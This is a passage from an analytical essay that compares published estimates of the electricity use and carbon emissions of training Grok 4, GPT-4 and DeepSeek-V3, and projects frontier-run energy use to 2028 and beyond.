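Most of the gap comes from the electricity estimates. Epoch AI's estimate of electricity use per chip is 1.7 to 1.8 times as high, mainly because it includes the rest of the servers and the network. Its estimate of carbon intensity is 1.2 to 1.3 times as high because it assumes gas turbines at the Memphis site.

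If these inferences are right, Epoch AI's estimate is the better one, because training requires servers as well as GPUs. At 650 watts per GPU, with a server overhead of 1.5 and a PUE of 1.2, the run would use 288 GWh. These values fit measurements on other H100 systems. At 0.49 kg per kWh, the emissions would be about 141,000 tonnes.

However, none of this tests the number of chip-hours, which both estimates appear to share. Epoch AI based that number on what was known about Grok 3's training and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled it up, and warns that xAI's public statements are often vague. If the real number were 400 million chip-hours, both estimates would be almost 40% too low, even if their power and grid figures were accurate.

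The size of the site provides a rough check on the 310 GWh total. Ostrovsky reports that xAI brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days. A site of that size would take 92 days at full power to use 310 GWh. That is a believable length for a large training run, so the total is at least physically plausible.

Comparisons can make the same amount of electricity look large or small. Ostrovsky equates Grok 4's training with a year's energy for a town of 4,000 Americans, which matches Epoch AI's figures only if the town's energy includes everything from petrol to industrial fuel. The same 310 GWh would supply about 29,000 homes for a year at the 29 kWh a day that Ostrovsky gives for an average household.

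Both estimates for Grok 4 exceed the 60,000 tonnes that Wang and colleagues estimate for all 5,227 popular open models combined. But the lower estimate falls within their range of 36,000 to 84,000 tonnes, so it doesn't firmly establish that this one closed model emitted more than all the open ones. Epoch AI's estimate is nearly twice the top of that range.

### GPT-4

OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's size, training hardware or training time. According to unconfirmed reports from 2023, the run used about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, or 54 to 60 million A100-hours, and several estimates seem to start from these figures.

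Stanford HAI gives 5,184 tonnes, which it had already published in its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*. Running 25,000 A100s at their rated 400 watts for 90 days would use 21,600 MWh, which at 0.24 kg per kWh comes to exactly 5,184 tonnes. If Stanford HAI calculated its figure this way, it again left out servers and cooling, and it assumed a grid much cleaner than the US average.

*The environmental impact of ICT* gives an estimate of 3,088 tonnes, which comes from a 2024 paper by Jiang and colleagues. The estimate is based on 7,200 MWh of electricity. At rated power, 25,000 A100s would use that much in 30 days and 10,000 V100s would use it in 100 days, so the total alone isn't enough to tell which calculation, if either, the Jiang paper used. The total is a third of the GPU electricity that the reported run would have needed.

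A much-quoted estimate of 50 GWh is probably too high. Nvidia rates an eight-GPU A100 server at up to 6.5 kW. At that rating, the 3,125 servers needed for 25,000 GPUs would use 43.9 GWh in 90 days, and a PUE of 1.2 would raise the total to 52.7 GWh. The similar total suggests, but does not confirm, that the 50 GWh estimate assumes servers run at their full rating. Servers normally draw less than that during training, so such an estimate would overstate the energy used.

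| Estimate for GPT-4 | Electricity | Carbon intensity (kg per kWh) | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The environmental impact of ICT* | 7.2 GWh | 0.429 | 3,088 t |
| Stanford HAI (inputs inferred) | 21.6 GWh | 0.24 | 5,184 t |
| Morand and colleagues | 32.8 GWh | 0.372 | 12,200 t |
| Much-quoted figure, at the US average | 50 GWh | 0.385 | 19,250 t |

The electricity figures span a factor of seven, and comparing only emissions would miss most of the disagreement. Stanford HAI's apparent electricity figure is three times the one from Jiang and colleagues, but its emissions figure is only 1.7 times as high because it is based on a cleaner grid.

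Applying the A100 values used by Wang and colleagues (400 watts per GPU, a server overhead of 1.31 and a PUE of 1.2) to the reported chips and dates gives 34 to 38 GWh, close to the estimate by Morand and colleagues. At the US average of 0.385 kg per kWh, emissions would be 13,000 to 14,500 tonnes. These figures are sound only if the unconfirmed reports of the chips and dates are accurate.

In *Training AI models doesn't emit that much*, Masley uses 15,000 tonnes as a high-end figure, partly to allow for failed training runs. This seems to fit the range above, but it covers more than the final run.

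These differences affect comparisons between the electricity used for training and for queries. *The environmental impact of ICT* multiplies 2.5 billion ChatGPT queries a day by 0.3 watt-hours each, which gives 750 MWh a day. It concludes that ten days of queries use more electricity than training GPT-4 did. With Morand and colleagues' figure of 32.8 GWh for training, it would take 44 days, and with 50 GWh, 67 days. Queries overtake training within months under all three figures, but the ten-day result depends on the lowest one.

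### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 is an open model, and its developer reported 2.788 million H800-hours for the whole training. These hours can be checked against the model's compute of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is not possible for Grok 4. Dividing the compute by the chip-hours gives an average speed of 327 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or 33% of the H800's 16-bit peak. This is similar to the values for Llama 3.1 405B and Apertus, so the reported hours are believable. DeepSeek did not publish the power draw or the training site.

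Stanford HAI estimates the run's emissions at 597 tonnes. If every H800 drew its rated 700 watts and nothing else used electricity, the run would have used 1,952 MWh, and the estimate would imply a carbon intensity of 0.306 kg per kWh. China's recent average is roughly 0.56 kg per kWh. The next table applies that average to three assumptions about power use.

| Power assumed | Electricity | Emissions at 0.56 kg per kWh |
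|---|---|---|
| 350 W per GPU, nothing else | 976 MWh | 550 t |
| 700 W per GPU, nothing else | 1,952 MWh | 1,090 t |
| 650 W per GPU, server overhead of 1.5, PUE of 1.2 | 3,262 MWh | 1,830 t |

Assuming 350 watts, the rating of the H800's plug-in card version, gives the estimate closest to Stanford HAI's 597 tonnes. But DeepSeek used the server version, which has a higher rating. At that rating, with normal allowances for servers and cooling, training would emit 597 tonnes only if the grid emitted about 0.18 kg per kWh. DeepSeek could have trained the model on such a grid in a region with a lot of hydropower, but an outsider who doesn't know the site should expect something nearer 1,800 tonnes.

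Stanford HAI's figures for different models don't all follow one method, so comparing them is unreliable. Stanford HAI lists 597 tonnes for DeepSeek-V3, but the rate that fits both Grok models, 0.296 kg per hour, would give 825. The 8,930 tonnes listed for Llama 3.1 405B is Meta's own disclosure. GPT-3 is listed at 588 tonnes, although Patterson and colleagues calculated 552.

By Stanford HAI's figures, training Grok 4 emitted 122 times as much carbon as training DeepSeek-V3. Grok 4 used about 88 times as many chip-hours. If both runs used the same electricity per chip-hour, and emitted 0.49 kg of CO2 per kWh for Grok 4 (gas power) and 0.56 kg for DeepSeek-V3 (the Chinese average), the ratio of emissions would fall to 77. Grok 4's emissions would still be far higher, but inconsistent assumptions may account for over a third of the published ratio.

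### Models released in 2026

Closed developers now publish fewer inputs than they did when GPT-3 was released. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that developers have not disclosed the full training compute, energy or emissions of several recent frontier models. Stanford HAI finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also withhold parameter counts, dataset sizes and training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. Without these figures, outsiders can't use the 6ND rule or the accelerator-hours method.

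Epoch AI's fallback, as Stanford HAI describes it, is to infer a model's compute from its benchmark scores by comparing it with models whose compute is known. This assumes that models with similar scores needed similar compute, which is often wrong. Stanford HAI points out that a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model does about as well as Grok 4 on several benchmarks, though Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many parameters. On one mathematics exam, Stanford HAI reports 78% for Olmo 3 and 93% for Grok 4. Yet by Epoch AI's estimate, Grok 4's GPUs used around 200 times as much electricity as those that pretrained the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

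Buildings are harder to hide than parameters. Epoch AI studies large data centres in satellite images, which show cooling equipment, and a site's power capacity is often public. An estimator can multiply that capacity by the length of the run:

emissions = average site power × running time × share of the site used for training × carbon intensity

This method doesn't require FLOP or utilisation figures, and the site's power already includes servers and cooling. But the share used by the training run is usually a guess, because a site may also run finished models, host experiments or train several models at once. A 500 MW site running at full load for 100 days would use 1,200 GWh, and the training run might account for a quarter of that or nearly all of it.

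Some open developers still publish enough for a useful estimate. Reflection's Beam used about 3.2 million GPU-hours for pretraining and 7.1 million for its main reinforcement learning campaign. At an assumed 1.1 kW per GPU, with a server overhead of 1.5 and a PUE of 1.2, pretraining would have used about 6.3 GWh and reinforcement learning up to 14 GWh. At the US average of 0.385 kg per kWh, emissions from the two stages come to at most about 7,900 tonnes. The true total is probably lower because GPUs draw less power while they wait for answers during reinforcement learning.

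For closed models, a credible estimate may have to cover a whole group of products. *Measured from the feed* (2026) estimates the 2026 footprint of AI video generation, including 20 to 40 training runs a year. It takes its training inputs from a few published runs of small open models and scales them up to allow for research and development. The 95th percentile estimate is 2.4 times the 5th for electricity and 17.1 times the 5th for emissions.

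Most of that extra spread comes from not knowing which grid supplied the electricity. If the errors in electricity and carbon intensity are independent and log-normal, carbon intensity alone must span a factor of about 15 and account for about 90% of the variance on a logarithmic scale. For Grok 4, the site and its gas turbines are known, so far more of the uncertainty comes from chip-hours and far less from the grid.

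### A three-year projection

The formula can also run forward. If utilisation and overheads stay the same, the electricity for a frontier run, meaning one for a model among the most capable of its time, changes like this:

future electricity = current electricity × (growth in compute / growth in FLOP per joule)^years

Both growth factors are per year. In other words, electricity grows only as far as compute outpaces the efficiency of the chips.

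Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index says hardware energy efficiency improves by 40% a year. The 2026 edition says leading chips do about ten times as much computation per watt as those of a decade ago, which works out to about 26% a year. At 40% a year, they would do about 29 times as much. The two figures may cover different periods and chips, but the gap is large enough to affect a projection.

A suitable growth rate for compute is harder to find. Stanford HAI writes that the computing power behind notable models has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, but its data show that this figure is for the total capacity of AI chips worldwide. Companies use those chips for many training runs and for serving customers, so the compute for one run need not grow at the same rate.

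Electricity use can be forecast more directly from Ostrovsky's finding that the power required to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year. For runs of the same length, that doubling would let compute grow by a factor of 2.8 a year if efficiency improves by 40% annually, or 2.5 with the lower figure of 26%. Electricity use would grow at the same rate in both cases, because it depends only on power and running time.

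Starting from Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 and doubling the power each year, with run length unchanged, gives this projection:

| Year | Electricity per run | Emissions at 0.385 kg per kWh | Emissions at 0.49 kg per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 310 GWh | 120,000 t | 150,000 t |
| 2026 | 620 GWh | 240,000 t | 300,000 t |
| 2027 | 1,240 GWh | 480,000 t | 610,000 t |
| 2028 | 2,480 GWh | 950,000 t | 1.2 million t |

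The method can be tested against past growth. Training GPT-3 used 1,287 MWh in 2020, so by Epoch AI's estimate, electricity use per frontier run grew about 240-fold in five years, or about threefold a year. This is well above the doubling in the table.

Longer runs explain the difference. GPT-3's training drew an average of 3.6 MW for 14.8 days. If Grok 4's drew 140 MW for 92 days, power grew 2.1-fold a year and running time 1.4-fold. A 2020 projection from GPT-3 that doubled power each year but kept running time fixed would have predicted about 41 GWh for 2025, less than a seventh of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

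The table below compares three ways of projecting from 2025 to 2028. The fourfold growth in compute is an illustrative figure to show how much a higher rate would matter.

| Assumption | Growth over three years | Electricity in 2028 | Emissions at 0.385 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power doubles each year, run length unchanged | 8 times | 2,480 GWh | 0.95 million t |
| Compute grows 4 times a year, efficiency 1.4 times | 23 times | 7,230 GWh | 2.8 million t |
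| Electricity triples each year, as in 2020–25 | 27 times | 8,370 GWh | 3.2 million t |

The results differ by more than a factor of three after three years, and all of them depend on an uncertain estimate of Grok 4's chip-hours. Small errors in the growth rate also compound. If power grew by a factor of 2.5 each year instead of doubling, the 2028 figure would be almost twice as high.

### What limits growth

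Power supply makes the highest projections doubtful. Ostrovsky expects the first phase of a new Meta data centre to come online by early 2028 with a capacity of 1.7 GW. At full load for 92 days, the whole site would use about 3,750 GWh. A run of the same length that used 7,230 GWh would need an average of 3.3 GW, nearly the capacity of two such sites.

Run length can't keep growing as it did between GPT-3 and Grok 4. If electricity use per run tripled every year while power only doubled, a run would last about 310 days by 2028, and few developers would want to wait that long while better chips and methods appeared.

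Training a frontier model could require 10 GW by the end of the decade, according to Ostrovsky. If power demand starts at 140 MW in 2025 and doubles every year, it reaches only 4.5 GW in 2030, so reaching 10 GW would take a higher starting point or growth by a factor of about 2.35 a year. The largest US power plant has a capacity of about 7 GW. Ostrovsky expects developers to get around this limit by linking several data centres with fibre-optic cable.

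An estimate for a run split across several sites would have to weight each site's carbon intensity by its share of the electricity. An outsider would therefore need to know where the sites were and how the developer divided the work between them. Slower links between sites might also lower utilisation.

A 92-day run at 10 GW would use about 22 TWh and, at 0.385 kg per kWh, emit 8.5 million tonnes. *The environmental impact of ICT* cites an International Energy Agency (IEA) outlook in which all data centres use around 1,000 TWh in 2030 and emit 320 million tonnes. One run would account for over 2% of either total. That is conceivable, but the totals could include only a few runs of this size a year alongside everything else data centres do.

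More reinforcement learning would make a projection based on compute inaccurate sooner than one based on power. Suppose a future run spent a third of its FLOP on generating answers, at five times the energy per FLOP of pretraining. It would use 2.3 times as much electricity as a run that spent the same number of FLOP entirely on pretraining. A projection of site power and running time avoids this error because it doesn't convert FLOP into energy.

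Cleaner grids will probably affect emissions much less than growth in electricity use. In the IEA outlook, data-centre emissions roughly double by 2030, while electricity use rises 2.4 times from 415 TWh in 2024. That implies average carbon intensity would fall from about 0.39 to 0.32 kg per kWh, or 3% a year. Over three years, this would reduce projected emissions by less than a tenth.

Carbon intensity could rise at first at large AI sites because developers have turned to gas turbines, as grid connections take too long. Ostrovsky puts the nonrenewable share of data centres' energy at about 60% in 2020 and 65% in 2026, compared with 57% for the US grid, and thinks it may fall towards 2030 as more sites connect to the grid. These shares can't be used directly in the formula because emissions also depend on how the nonrenewable energy is generated. If all of the 65% came from gas, it would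 add 0.23 kg per kWh with efficient power stations (0.35 kg per kWh) or 0.42 kg per kWh with turbines (0.64 kg per kWh).

### Hugging Carbon's projection to 2035

Wang and colleagues project that annual training emissions from popular open models will rise 8% a year, from about 40,000 tonnes in 2024 to 94,000 in 2035. They estimate that emissions from the same group of models had grown about 90-fold over the previous four years, or roughly threefold a year.

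The projection appears to follow the IEA's outlook for data centres rather than the growth of training. The IEA expects data centres' share of global electricity demand to rise from 1.3% in 2024 to 2.8% in 2030 and about 3.1% in 2035. The share therefore grows by a factor of about 2.4 from 2024 to 2035, and the projected emissions grow by almost exactly the same factor.

Scaling emissions this way assumes that open-model training uses a constant share of data-centre electricity, even though data centres also stream video, store files and run finished models. Ignoring growth in the world's total electricity demand makes the projection too low, while ignoring any improvement in carbon intensity makes it too high. These two errors nearly cancel up to 2030, since data centres' share of world electricity rises 2.2 times and the IEA expects their emissions to roughly double.

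Tying the projection to electricity supply at least keeps it physically possible. If emissions from these models kept tripling every year, they would reach about 7 billion tonnes in 2035, roughly a fifth of the world's current CO2 emissions. Annual doubling would give 82 million tonnes, almost 900 times the published projection. The available data provide little basis for choosing a 2035 figure between the results of 8% growth and annual doubling.

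The 94,000-tonne forecast covers only open models with more than 5,000 downloads, not AI training in general. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 had already emitted over one and a half times that amount in 2025.
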